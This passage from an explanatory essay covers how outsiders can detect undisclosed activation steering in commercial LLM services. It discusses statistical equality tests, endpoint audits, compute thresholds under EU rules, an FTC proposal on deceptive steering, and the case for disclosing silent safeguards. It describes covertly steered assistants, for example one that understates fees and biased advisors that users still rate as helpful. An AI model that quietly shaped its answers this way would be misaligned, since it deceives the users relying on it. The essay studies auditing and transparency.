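Customers, journalists and regulators usually can't see logs or activations, but they can test whether a service's answers have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from a service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4 per cent, so it would detect a typical change about three times in four. In summer 2024 they tested 31 endpoints that offered four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights.

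A difference doesn't show that a provider did anything wrong, or that it used steering. Providers also compress models to save money, fine-tune them and add watermarks. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that differences in serving software could make the test give false results, and that the test became almost useless when only a fifth of the answers came from a substituted model.

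The rank-based test ranks the service's answer to each prompt among answers from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely, so the auditor checks for departures from that pattern.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a commercial model with secret weights, but they can compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. The study of 189 endpoints did this by recording single-token probabilities, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. This method works only if the provider reveals these probabilities, and it would miss a steering vector that was already active when monitoring began.

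*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines a change as a difference in the model's parameters. Activation steering doesn't change the parameters, so by this definition an alarm caused by a steering vector would be a false positive. The alarm would still be useful, because users care whether the answers changed.

Narrow conditional steering is the hardest to detect. If a vector affects 0.03 per cent of traffic, the share Anthropic estimated for its hidden safeguard, the chance that 1,000 random requests include even one steered answer is

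1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

Outsiders who suspect that a model is being steered against a particular group can test for it by sending the same questions from two sets of test accounts that differ only in language or another relevant detail. A single odd answer would not prove steering.

### Official rules

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's duties under European rules only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

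Building a steering vector comes nowhere near that. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes roughly

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²²

calculations, a third of which is 2.8 × 10²². Running the model on 1,000 example texts of 100 tokens takes about

2 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ = 1.4 × 10¹⁵,

or one twenty-millionth of the threshold. Compute is a poor guide to risk here, since a vector that triples false refusals costs no more to build than a harmless one. Falling below the threshold also settles only whether the bank becomes a provider of the model. Other laws may still apply to its service.

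The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has considered hidden changes to outputs more directly. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that steering a system's answers against consumers' reasonable expectations may be illegal deception. The statement uses "steer" in the ordinary sense, not specifically for activation steering. A company may be able to avoid deception by truthfully disclosing what its model is designed to do.

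The proposal focuses on undisclosed ideological objectives, and the FTC (2026) invited comments on it until 31 July. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* urges the FTC to abandon it and rejects the idea that removing bias from an AI system deceives consumers. But the underlying law prohibits deceptive business conduct in general, so a bank that steered its assistant to understate fees could be breaking that law whether or not the FTC adopts the proposal.

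### Telling users

One reason to disclose steering is that users are unlikely to discover it themselves. In the hidden-objective experiment that Nonalgorithmic summarises, 86.5 per cent of participants who asked about emotional problems called one of the biased advisors helpful, compared with 87.2 per cent for the neutral one.

Disclosure also helps the deployer find mistakes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) argues that users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so a hidden restriction could grow without anyone outside noticing. After Anthropic made its safeguard visible, a reader of that post reported learning from a notice that the system had moved them to an older model while they were checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper.

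Anthropic makes the best argument for secrecy, which is that attackers can probe a visible safeguard. A slightly worse answer gives them much less information than a warning does. According to the post, silence probably makes a safeguard more robust, but it is then unclear why Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more serious. Secrecy is also bad for honest users, who have to wonder whether any bad answer was deliberate.

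Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* proposes that AI companies promise not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers. Employees could then report violations. Companies could also publish a "system spec" that covers the whole service, including anything that changes the model's behaviour while it runs. Forethought admits that such promises offer weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them eventually.

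A deployer can usually disclose the purpose of steering without publishing the vector or the exact condition that triggers it. If steering only makes a harmless change in style, a notice on every answer would be tiresome. The bank could instead state in the app that its assistant gives short answers on some topics and that customers can ask for more detail. If steering limits the help a customer receives, the notice should appear with the affected answer. Anthropic's replacement safeguard does this in its apps by showing users which model handled their request. Developers who connect their own software to the model receive a reason when a request is blocked.

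Telling customers about the steering doesn't make a bad steering vector acceptable, because a customer who knows that the assistant gives short answers still can't tell that a particular answer left out the advice to freeze the card.
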